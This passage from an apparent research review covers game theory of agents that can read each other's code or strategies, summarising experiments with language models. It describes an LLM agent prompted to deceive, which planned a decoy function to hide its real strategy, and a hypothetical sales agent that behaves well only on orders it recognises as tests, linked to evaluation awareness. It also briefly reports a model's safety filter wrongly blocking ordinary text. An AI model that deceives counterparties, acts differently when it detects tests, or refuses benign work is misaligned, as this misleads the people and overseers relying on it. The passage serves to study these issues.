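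*A*₁(*t*) + βγ *A*₂(*t*) × Σ γ^(*t* − *k*) *A*₁(*k*), summed over all earlier times *k*,

where γ discounts older moves and β sets the strength of the shaping. If player 1 has done well recently, the sum is positive, and training reinforces moves that help player 2. If it has done badly, training reinforces moves that hurt player 2. Player 1 thus learns to reciprocate. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, which adds up the second part over all the other players.

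In the coin game, two models trained this way earned an average of 41.6 each, compared with 27.5 for two greedy models and about 50 for full cooperation. Against greedy models, they earned 26.2 while their opponents earned 30.0, so they were still slightly exploitable. Piche and colleagues also froze these models and trained a new one to earn as much as possible against them. The new model learned to cooperate, whereas a model given the same kind of training against GPT-OSS-120B had learned to deceive it.

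The method isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a model from another family broke down into malformed output. Training also requires the other player's advantages, and therefore its rewards, which a competing firm would have little reason to share. Once trained, the models need only the information any player would have.

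## Language models that read and rewrite each other's strategies

Opponent shaping changes an agent's parameters through many rounds of training. A quicker option is to have a language model read the rival's current program and write a new program of its own before the next game. The new program can differ completely from the model's previous one, so strategies don't have to change in small steps as they do in gradient learning, and they aren't guaranteed to converge. This approach also depends on whether the model can work out what a program does by reading it.

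### Predicting moves from code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner built a benchmark called SPARC to test this ability. It uses 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod, a public Python library. The programs are between 23 and 278 lines long, and 85 of them use random numbers. A language model reads one program at a time and predicts whether that program would cooperate on all ten moves against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers found the correct answers by running the programs.

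A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name without following the code, so the researchers prepared two altered versions of every program, both with the original logic. The masked version removes the comments and gives each class (the block of code that defines a strategy) a meaningless name. The obfuscated version also replaces all function and variable names with random strings.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
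|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1, answering at once | 78.4% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best model, o4-mini, lost less than four points when all the names were removed, so it wasn't relying mainly on them. It may still have recognised some strategies by their structure, since the library is public and probably in its training data. Mistral Small did worse than a coin toss until it was prompted to reason step by step, which nearly doubled its score on the original programs.

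Some of the models' extra mistakes on programs that use random numbers may be errors in the scoring. If the researchers ran each program only once, as their description suggests, a program that defects one time in ten would count as fully cooperative 35% of the time. A model that correctly expected a defection would then be marked wrong.

SPARC is also easier than the problem a player faces in an open-source game. The opponent in the question never changes its move, and the programs in the library react only to past moves, so a model never has to predict a program that is predicting it. But the models tested are all from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

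### Ten rounds of rewriting

In the main experiment, Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote the programs for both sides. Each match had ten rounds of rewriting, and the researchers ran every pairing ten times. In each round, the model described its strategy in words, then turned the description into Python. Both the model and its program could read the opponent's code, though the model saw only the previous round's version.

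The programs played either the Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten moves per round, or a version of the Coin Game, the coin-collecting game that Foerster and colleagues used for LOLA. Writing a program for the Coin Game is harder because it has to navigate a grid and there is no well-known strategy to copy.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents three different objectives. Payoff maximisers had to maximise their score and defend it. Cooperative agents also had to maximise their score, but without manipulating or harming the opponent. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever it helped, and their prompt reminded them that the opponent would see their code.

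Agents of every type generally earned the most when they played a cooperative agent. Payoff maximisers and deceptive agents exploited cooperative agents moderately, but deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. Payoff maximisers were the strongest type in the Coin Game, while no type was consistently best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper shows the payoffs for each pairing in bar charts without exact values.

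The researchers had GPT-4o compare each program with the opponent's previous one and judge whether the new program ignored the old one, copied it, defended against it, tried to exploit a weakness in it, or was mainly a feint, written to mislead. Only 9.9% of the programs written after the first round ignored the opponent's previous program. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and rarely tried to exploit anyone. Deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often and were the only ones to use feints with any regularity. Payoff maximisers mixed exploitation with defence. As with the payoffs, the paper plots the rates for each type of agent but doesn't give exact figures.

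The count of feints is questionable because GPT-4o also read the agent's private description of its strategy, which the opponent never saw. The one deceptive program that the paper prints in full, from the ninth round of a Coin Game match, shows why this matters. The agent had noticed that its opponent walked towards coins by a fixed rule, so it planned to simulate the opponent's reply to each move it could make and choose the best move. It also planned to hide the simulation behind a decoy function called "naive_greedy_move" and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved greedy rule.

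The finished program contains neither the decoy nor the comment, and the instructions for writing the code had forbidden comments. The simulation is visible in the code, but a judge who had read the plan could still reasonably call it a feint. The simulation also appears to have a bug. It passes the two coins to the prediction function in the wrong order, so the simulated opponent heads for the wrong coin. Kimi K2 seems to have analyzed its opponent's code correctly but failed to write a program that used that analysis.

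The researchers also measured how much each program used its opponent's code while running. They marked the opponent's code as an input and traced which variables and decisions it affected. This use was highest in the first round of both games and then dropped sharply. In the first round, the model has no earlier version to study, so only the program can read the opponent's code, and it does so while running. In later rounds, the model can read the previous version and build its conclusions into the new program.

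In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler from round to round as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. In the Coin Game, they became more complex until a slight decline in the last round. Tit for tat doesn't need the opponent's code, and it sustains cooperation in ordinary repeated games. The paper reports no comparison matches in which the agents couldn't see each other's programs, so the cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma may have come from repetition instead of transparency.

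Tit for tat isn't an equilibrium strategy in this game either. Two copies earn 30 points each over ten moves, but a program that cooperates nine times and then defects earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 against tit for tat, which has no move left to retaliate. A program that reads its opponent's code could find the planned defection in advance and respond to it. The agents gave up this ability, the one advantage an open-source game offers over an ordinary repeated game, when they dropped code-reading.

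### Which agents would spread

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the replicator equation to estimate which type of agent would take over a population. They measured the average payoff of each type against every other, this time over 50 moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers replaced both other types from every starting mixture. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, a population of all cooperative agents or all deceptive ones.

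Simple strategies that can't read code also produce two stable outcomes. Over 50 moves, tit for tat earns 150 points against its own copy and 49 against a program that always defects. The defector earns 54 against tit for tat and 50 against another defector. If *x* is the share of tit for tat in the population, it earns more than the defectors when

150*x* + 49(1 − *x*) > 54*x* + 50(1 − *x*),

which means *x* > 1/97. Tit for tat takes over if it starts above about 1% of the population and dies out if it starts below. The starting mixture therefore decides the outcome, and the same would be true of cooperative and deceptive agents, although their threshold may be very different.

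The paper calls its stable populations approximate program equilibria, but it tests a weaker condition. It counts a population as stable if neither of the other two types would earn more in it, whereas a program equilibrium requires that no other program would earn more, and nobody searched for one that would. Each type's payoff is also an average over all the programs Kimi K2 wrote for a particular objective, not the payoff of a single program. Because Kimi K2 is on both sides, the players share habits and blind spots, and a different model might find weaknesses that Kimi K2 overlooks in its own code. The results are better evidence of how three prompts affect one model than of which strategies would survive open competition.

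CliqueBot's main weakness is that it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. In a smaller experiment that addresses this, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code, using tools such as keyword searches. In ten matches of 20 moves, the programs cooperated 85.5% of the time. After both had cooperated on a move, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

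This result is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on a strategy like tit for tat if the code analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that always used the fallback would cooperate on every move without comparing any code. The models also weren't trying to exploit each other, so the experiment doesn't show that a test for similar code would be safe against a rival that knew how the test worked.

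### Improving one program at a time

Kimi K2 was free to respond to its opponent however it liked. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, instead ask a model for a best response and give it several attempts. Their method, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, works as follows for two agents, A and B:

1. Each agent starts with a simple program.
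2. B's program stays fixed. OpenAI's o4-mini reads its source code and writes a program for A.
3. The new program runs in a protected environment. If it crashes, the error message goes back to the model.
4. The two programs play several games, and the model receives a full record of the moves and rewards.
5. A method called TextGrad turns this feedback into written criticism and uses it to revise the prompt. The model then writes a better program for A, and steps 3 to 5 repeat a set number of times.
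6. The method saves the current pair of programs along with their total reward.
7. A's program now stays fixed while the model improves B's, and the agents continue to take turns.
8. At the end, the method returns the pair with the highest total reward from any point in the process.

Lin and colleagues tested this only in games where the agents have the same interests. In three of them, each player picks one of three actions and both receive the same payoff. The Climbing Game is meant to be difficult because the best outcome is next to the worst ones:

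| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A plays 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If A starts with the safe action 3, B's best response is action 2, for a payoff of 6. A then does best by also switching to action 2, which raises the payoff to 7. Neither agent can improve on this alone, so agents that play exact best responses would stay there, even though each could have received 11. The language model's programs reached 11 almost immediately. But a model that knows the payoffs can pick the largest number in the table without reading its partner's code, so this result provides little evidence about the value of transparency.

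Reading the partner's code matters more in the Penalty Game, where the agents earn 10 each if one plays action 1 and the other plays action 3. They lose points if both play 1 or both play 3. Because two outcomes are equally good, each agent needs to know which action its partner will take. When the agents could read each other's code, they coordinated after a single update.

The method was much less reliable in a foraging game on a grid, where both agents have to stand next to a piece of food and pick it up together. Average rewards rose and fell throughout and dropped towards the end, and some of the programs failed to run. The method returned the pair of programs from the 16th step because it had scored highest, which is a sensible way to choose a team but doesn't show that the programs had converged.

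The method also seems hard to apply to competition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to a program with a fixed move is to defect, so both agents would end up defecting. Step 8 might still return an earlier pair that cooperated, because its total reward was higher, even though either agent would gain by switching to a different program. In a zero-sum game, every pair has the same total reward, so step 8 couldn't distinguish between them.

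Lin and colleagues present the method as a practical form of program equilibrium, but the finished programs don't receive each other's code; only the model that writes them does. If the process settled, it would therefore reach an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the base game. A program like CliqueBot, which reacts to its opponent's program, could not arise this way.

### Best responses to a whole population

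In a competitive game, always responding to the rival's latest program can lead to endless cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this by keeping every program they produce. In each of 20 rounds, they calculate an equilibrium mixture of the programs so far. They then give Gemini 2.5 Pro descriptions of the programs in that mixture, or their source code, and it writes a new program to beat the mixture, which they add to the collection.

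The researchers tested the resulting programs in 1,000-throw rock-paper-scissors matches against 43 programs written by people, mostly for past competitions. They didn't use these opponents to produce their own programs, although Gemini's training data probably included rock-paper-scissors strategies. The table gives the average number of throws won minus throws lost.

| What Gemini received and how it worked | Average over all 43 opponents | Margin of defeat by the worst opponent |
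|---|---|---|
| No information about rivals, one attempt | +135.3 | 614.2 |
| Descriptions of rivals, one attempt | +130.2 | 66.7 |
| Descriptions of rivals, with revisions | +99.3 | 31.6 |
| Source code of rivals, with revisions | +159.8 | 37.7 |

Information about rivals hardly changed a program's average result but greatly improved its worst one. A program written without this information did well against most opponents but lost badly to one that could predict its moves. When Gemini had only one attempt, it did worse with rivals' source code than with descriptions, perhaps because it had too much to take in at once. With feedback and a chance to revise, code gave better overall results.

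The strongest program from these experiments used 32 methods of predicting the opponent's next move and gave the most weight to whichever had worked best recently. It also tried to infer how the opponent was predicting it, and played the move that would beat the opponent's planned response. It couldn't read the opponent's code during a match, so it relied only on past throws.

Hennes and colleagues also combined Gemini with AlphaEvolve, a system that makes many small changes to programs and keeps the ones that score well. In rock-paper-scissors, the combination had the smallest worst-case loss, 25.2 throws, but gained an average of only 50.5. In 100-hand matches of a simplified poker game, the combination's programs lost to a near-perfect equilibrium strategy by an average of 4.4 points. They won 110.3 points against an opponent that always calls, compared with 62.1 for the equilibrium strategy.

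These programs are close to an equilibrium by the paper's tests, but the tests can only show that the programs are at least somewhat exploitable, not how exploitable they are at most. In rock-paper-scissors, the most damaging of the 43 existing opponents is unlikely to be the most damaging one possible. An opponent that could read the final programs might do considerably better.

### Evolving Core War programs

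*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studies a longer arms race in Core War, a game in which programs fight over a computer's memory. In each round, the researchers evolve a new program to defeat the winners of earlier rounds. GPT-4.1 mini suggests changes, and the researchers test each version in simulated battles and keep the better ones.

For each change, the researchers give the language model a manual for the programming language and one program to improve. In later rounds, that program may be an earlier winner, because the researchers add all previous winners to the starting pool. The model can therefore see some of its opponents' code, but it is told only to improve the program's performance, not to counter a particular rival. The researchers find out which changes work against the opponents only by running the battles.

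The researchers first ran a single round against each of 294 programs written by people. For 96.3% of these opponents, at least one evolved program could win or draw. But a typical evolved program could do so against only 27.9% of them. It had specialised in the opponent it trained against, much as the attacker in the KataGo experiments learned to beat one Go program and little else.

They then ran the full process 96 times from different starting programs. Over successive rounds, the evolved programs did better on average against 317 human-written programs they had not trained against. One of them beat 80% of these opponents. That is different from beating the strongest human programs, which no model in the CodeClash experiments did.

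Kumar and colleagues found that programs from separate runs behaved more alike over time, but their code did not become more similar. They described a program's behaviour by its scores against all 317 human-written opponents. The runs seem to have found different ways to write programs that behave somewhat similarly.

Even the convergence in behaviour was weak. It is visible only in averages over many runs, and the best-fitting trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Programs also changed less from one round to the next, but this is partly because the method adds each new winner to a growing list of opponents, so each addition makes less difference to what the next program has to beat.

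Training new programs against up to ten previous winners, instead of only the latest, led to 77% fewer cycles in which one winner beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. A principal that updates its agent to beat only a rival's current version therefore risks losing to an earlier version.

The researchers also tested how well a program's strength can be predicted from its text. They converted each program into a list of numbers with a standard text-embedding model, then fitted a linear formula to predict how many human-written opponents the program could beat or draw with. The formula explained about 46% of the variation in that number among programs not used to fit it. Many of the evolved programs are probably close relatives, which may make the prediction easier. Still, the result suggests that a reader could learn something about a Core War program without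 running a battle.

### Strategies written in prose

Programs that analyse other programs are difficult to write, as the entrants in the 2013 tournament found. The Open-Strategy Dictator Game, which began as an online tournament in November 2025, avoids this problem by having players write their strategies in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or takes everything. A language model reads both players' strategies and determines which choice the dictator's strategy implies.

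In Round 18 of an early example tournament, the dictator's strategy was to share only with conditional cooperators, players who share with those who would do the same. The recipient's strategy promised to split the money equally with everyone. The model classified this as unconditional cooperation, so the dictator took all 60 units. In Round 14, the same recipient strategy gave half its money to a player whose strategy was to take everything.

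Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, analyses a later tournament with nine strategies. The value of receiving *v* units is ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Every pair of players meets twice, with each player as dictator once. Their combined payoffs from the two meetings have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Rival shares | Rival takes |
|---|---|---|
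| **Player shares** | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| **Player takes** | 7.55 | 4.11 |

A player gains only 0.68 by taking instead of sharing but loses 3.43, about five times as much, if the rival takes. Sharing with as many as five players is therefore worthwhile if it persuades one more to share in return. These payoffs favour cooperation more than the standard ones do. If players valued every unit equally, a split would be worth no more in total than one player taking everything, and mutual sharing would have no advantage.

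| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperative players, unless they are too generous | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Players who follow norms of reciprocity | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Anyone who seems kind or cooperative | 55.62 |
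| Universalizability | Anyone whose copies would share with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Players whose choices depend on the recipient in a complex way | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.08 |
| Selfish | No one | 40.43 |

The top three strategies all share selectively. For each of the other six, some strategy on the list does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Universal selfishness is still a Nash equilibrium, because nobody gains by sharing with players who always take.

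Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both reward cooperators and punish selfish players, but they treat unconditionally generous players differently. The coalition takes from generous players because their gifts make selfishness profitable. Chivalry protects them by taking from anyone who exploits them, including the coalition. The coalition also takes from Chivalry, which it treats as too generous, so the two strategies end up punishing each other.

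To find out which strategies would become common, Glass looked for populations in which each strategy's share matches its success. If *R*ᵢ is the average payoff of strategy *i* in the population, its share must be

*f*ᵢ = exp(β*R*ᵢ) / Σ exp(β*R*ₖ), summed over all strategies *k*,

where a larger β puts more weight on differences in payoff. With β at 20, almost 80% of 2,000 random starting mixtures led to a population divided equally among Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator. The rest led to a population of Mirror, Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous. Nearly everyone shares with everyone else in both, and total welfare differs by only 0.3%.

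The second population survives because exploiters lose more from Chivalry's retaliation than they gain. Suppose a coalition member enters a population with equal numbers of the five strategies. It takes from all of them except Mirror and gains 4 × 0.68 = 2.72. But Chivalry takes from it in response, and it loses 3.43, so it would have done better to cooperate. If less than about 26 units were at stake instead of 60, the gains would outweigh the loss and the coalition could spread.

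Glass calculates both outcomes from a fixed table of 81 decisions, and no one rewrites a strategy during the analysis. The outcomes therefore show how the nine given strategies would spread, but not what players would write next. A new strategy could change the result because, as with programs, no strategy is best against every possible rival.

The language model that interprets the strategies also has more influence on the outcome than a computer that runs code. When two copies of Mirror meet, each shares if and only if the other would, so they could consistently both share or both take. FairBot resolves this ambiguity through Löb's theorem, and εGroundedFairBot through a small chance of unconditional cooperation. Here, the language model simply interprets a reciprocal strategy as meant to be cooperative. The cooperation comes partly from the interpreter's judgement, and both players have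 to accept the same interpreter.

For this set of strategies, the choice of interpreter made little difference. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the 81. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 78, although its safety filters mistakenly blocked the text in eight cases and another Claude model replaced it for those. The disagreements were all about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy was generous enough to count as supporting selfish players. A player who misreads a rival's strategy and wrongly shares loses 0.68, but a player whose own strategy looks less cooperative than it is can lose 3.43 each time a rival reads it.

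## Code that is only partly visible or that misleads

In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each player writes a strategy in prose, and the language model that decides for them reads both in full. A company that deploys an AI agent will rarely show its rivals that much. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects to conditional commitments partly because it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code. Publishing a neural network's weights may not help much, because people can't yet read weights the way they read a short program. According to *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of an Anthropic team that studies the inside of language models, "nobody really knows how they work internally".

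Weights are also hard for another network to read. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, point out that when two networks read each other, at least one must take as input a network at least as large as itself, but most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. In practice, a rival may only be able to query an agent, or may know only which base model the agent uses.

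### Checking that the code shown is the code that runs

A principal who publishes code must also show that the published code is the code that actually plays. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, identify this as an obstacle to using program equilibria in practice. A signed receipt, such as the one that *AEX* (2026) attaches to a model's requests and outputs, shows who vouches for an answer but not which code produced it. The receipt may also come from the party that might be cheating, as *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes.

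Special hardware can provide better evidence. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is part of a processor that runs code in isolation, so that even the machine's operating system can't read or change it. In remote attestation, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code in the enclave and signs it. In the parts trade, the buyer would check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program it has read. A new random number in each exchange prevents the supplier from replaying an old answer.

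From this, the buyer would learn which program is running, but not whether it is any good. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes this as "code identity, not benignity". The fingerprint is useful only if someone has audited the source code and anyone who compiles it gets the same fingerprint. If the program is a neural network, the buyer learns which weights are running but still can't predict what they will do. Attestation also can't show that the supplier will act on the program's decision, since the warehouse could ship cheap parts regardless. The buyer must also trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. According to *FlashProve-Next*, this kind of attestation works only on certain graphics processors, and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

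A supplier can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced an output, without revealing the weights or asking anyone to trust the hardware. However, *FlashProve-Next* reports that the most efficient earlier system needs about 71 to 93 times as long on each processor as an ordinary eight-processor deployment needs to read the prompt. Such systems also prove results for a copy of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. The real model's rounding can make its output differ from the copy's, especially in long texts, and then even an honest supplier can't produce a proof.

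### Beliefs instead of code

Duclaux and colleagues model partial visibility by giving each program a belief about which program its opponent submitted, instead of showing it the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program on a fixed list. A transparency map determines which belief a program receives, based on the program its opponent submits. Visibility is complete if the belief always puts probability 1 on the opponent's actual program, and there is no visibility if the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits.

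To act on uncertain information, each program works out what it would do against every candidate on the list, then adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least its caution level, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose that DupocBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, can't see its opponent's code. It is given a 60% probability that the opponent is another DupocBot, 25% that it is a CooperateBot and 15% that it is a DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, and their combined probability of 85% is enough for it to cooperate at a caution level of 0.8 but not at 0.9. At 0.8, a DefectBot that produces these probabilities can exploit DupocBot, which it couldn't do if DupocBot saw its code.

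### Deviations that the opponent cannot see

Partial information supports cooperation only if it reveals something about how the opponent will act. Duclaux and colleagues say a player has undetectable deviations if it can change what its program does without changing what its opponent sees. More precisely, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action, some replacement program must take that action and give the opponent the same belief as the original did.

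They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria lead to exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. ("Pure" means that no player chooses at random.) The proof starts from any pure program equilibrium, in which player 1's program takes action *a* and player 2's takes action *b*.

1. Let *x* be player 1's best response to *b* in the base game.
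2. By assumption, player 1 has a replacement program that takes action *x* and looks the same to player 2.
3. If player 1 submits the replacement, player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still takes action *b*.
4. Player 1 now earns the payoff of *x* against *b*. In an equilibrium, no replacement earns more, so *a* must do at least as well against *b* as *x* does.
5. Since *x* is a best response to *b*, *a* is one too.
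6. The same argument shows that *b* is a best response to *a*. The two actions are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

Every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium under any transparency map, as it does under full visibility, because players can submit programs that ignore their input.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem leaves only mutual defection. For example, suppose that the buyer can't read the supplier's code but can send test orders before the real one:

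```
SalesAgent(order):
    if order looks like a test: ship good parts
    otherwise: ship cheap parts
```

This agent has the same perfect test record as an honest one. If the buyer's program pays every agent with a perfect record, the supplier earns 5 by submitting this agent and 3 by submitting an honest one. A buyer that anticipates this has no reason to pay either agent.

Duclaux and colleagues note that testing can deter cheating only if a program can't distinguish the tests from the real interaction. AI researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness, and Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* opens with Anthropic's work on this ability in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the sales agent can't tell test orders from real ones and ships cheap parts 1% of the time, 100 test orders will catch it with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and 300 will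 catch it with probability 95%. Reading the source code would expose the trick immediately, unless the programmer had disguised it with something like the decoy function that one of Kimi K2's deceptive agents planned.

### How much visibility cooperation needs

To find out how cooperation depends on visibility, Duclaux and colleagues varied the transparency map while keeping the eight programs from their full-visibility experiment. The payoffs were again 3, 2, 0 and −1. They built the maps from a measure of distance *d* between programs. When the opponent submits a particular program, each candidate receives a probability proportional to

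exp(−*d*/*T*),

where *d* is the candidate's distance from the submitted program and *T* controls how blurred the belief is. At *T* = 1, for instance, a candidate at distance 1 is about 37% as likely as the true program.

For behavioural signals, the distance *d* between two programs is the number of opponents on the list against which they act differently. DefectBot and OBot have a distance of 1 because they differ only in how they treat CooperateBot. For syntactic signals, *d* is the number of edits it takes to turn one program's source code into the other's, relative to the length of the code.

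The transparency level puts both kinds on the same scale. Let *B* be the opponent's program, drawn at random from *N* equally likely programs, and let *S* be a candidate drawn from the resulting belief. The transparency level is

*t* = 1 − *H*(*B* | *S*)/log₂ *N*,

where *H*(*B* | *S*) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about *B* after seeing *S*. With eight programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. At *t* = 0.48, 1.56 bits remain, about as much uncertainty as in a choice among three equally likely programs.

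The researchers tested transparency levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at several caution levels. For each combination, they calculated all equilibria and ran the replicator equation from random starting populations. The table gives the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
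| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at *t* = 0.47 led to mutual defection. At *t* = 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. At a caution level of 0.5, players needed very little information. Setting *t* to 0.14 leaves about as much uncertainty as six equally likely programs, and 0.07 about as much as seven. Programs with a caution level of 1 needed full visibility because they cooperate only when certain.

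Below the thresholds, almost all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were three narrow ranges of *t* with behavioural signals: 0.03 at caution 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 at caution 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 at caution 0.9. In these ranges, populations kept cycling among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot without settling, and both players cooperated in about 20% of encounters on average.

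The exact thresholds probably don't generalize to other agents. The transparency level measures what a program would learn from a single candidate drawn from its belief, but each program receives the whole list of probabilities. All eight programs differ in behaviour and code, so each one produces a different list whenever *t* is above 0. A program designed to use the whole list could identify its opponent exactly, even at *t* = 0.01. The eight programs can't do this because they only compare a sum of probabilities with their caution level.

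For the same reason, the theorem on undetectable deviations doesn't explain the defection below the thresholds. Every change of program is visible below the thresholds, but the beliefs differ too little for these programs to punish defectors while cooperating with each other. The all-or-nothing rule may also explain the sudden jumps, which might not occur with agents that respond gradually.

The results also depend on an unproved assumption, carried over from the full-visibility experiment, that DupocBot doesn't find its proofs in the two undecided pairings. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria appeared at some low transparency levels, disappeared as transparency rose, and then came back. Duclaux and colleagues don't claim that more visibility always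 helps, since it also changes the beliefs the programs respond to.

### Seeing only how alike two agents are

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study agents that see a single number, which measures how differently the two agents' policies behave. Each principal submits a policy that chooses an action based on this number. A simple policy cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise.

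In one example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn independently for each player. The payoffs are those of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, except that defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5. If both players use a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the noise never exceeds the threshold, so they always cooperate and earn 3 each.

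Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 in order to defect occasionally. The gap is now 0.1, so it cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, and defects 20% of the time. The other player sees the same gap and defects 10% of the time. In this game, a player always gains 1 point by defecting and always loses 3 when the other player defects, so the deviator gains 0.2 points on average and loses 0.3. Its average payoff falls to 2.9, and larger deviations lower it further. The players are therefore in equilibrium, although neither knows the other's policy.

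With the standard payoffs, where defecting against a cooperator earns 5, the cooperative equilibrium breaks down because a player can raise its average payoff to 3.08 by lowering its threshold to 0.9. Whether similarity can support cooperation therefore depends on how sharply the measured similarity changes when a player deviates.

With a suitable measure, seeing only how similar the policies are can support as much cooperation as seeing their full code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that for any strategies that give each player at least its minimax value, some measure of difference makes those strategies the outcome of an equilibrium. The measure can be as simple as 0 if both players submit the intended policies and 1 if either doesn't. Each policy plays its intended strategy if the number is 0 and punishes the other player if it is 1. This is essentially CliqueBot, except that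 whoever supplies the number makes the comparison instead of the program itself. The theorem shows that one number can be enough, but it doesn't show that a natural measure of similarity would be.

More natural measures can also make it easier to agree on an equilibrium. A second theorem covers symmetric games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two actions. It assumes that the measure treats the players alike, that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does, and that large differences reveal nothing further about the opponent. Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff unless another equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. The main reason is that a player who earned less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. The example with a payoff of 4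 meets the condition on payoffs, but the standard Prisoner's Dilemma does not.

The researchers then tested whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way. In their more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, an action is a mathematical function, and a player cooperates more the closer its function is to a particular target. Each player receives −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. Two networks took turns learning a best response to each other. In all 26 runs from random starting points, at least one player ended below −5, and the average payoff was −5.26.

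Learning from scratch fails because cooperating with similar policies helps a player only if the opponent already does the same. The researchers therefore pretrained each network to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated policies. With this pretraining, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the two players usually received almost equal payoffs. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining but quickly became less cooperative once they began training against each other.

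### When a similarity score misleads

Language models may cooperate based on a similarity score even if the score is meaningless. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they were playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent that was between 0% and 100% similar to them. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and stopped cooperating at higher scores. Each result comes from only ten answers.

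A principal in the model of Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues has an incentive to submit a cooperative policy, because a less cooperative one would change the number its opponent sees. In these experiments, the score was fixed before the model chose, so defecting couldn't change it. The models that cooperated often treated the score as the probability *b* that the other player would make the same choice. If the other player copies a switch to defection with probability *b* and otherwise cooperates, defecting earns

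5(1 − *b*) + *b* = 5 − 4*b*

with the standard payoffs, which is less than 3 when *b* is above 1/2. Whether this is sound reasoning is controversial. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects that a choice causes, recommends defection at any score.

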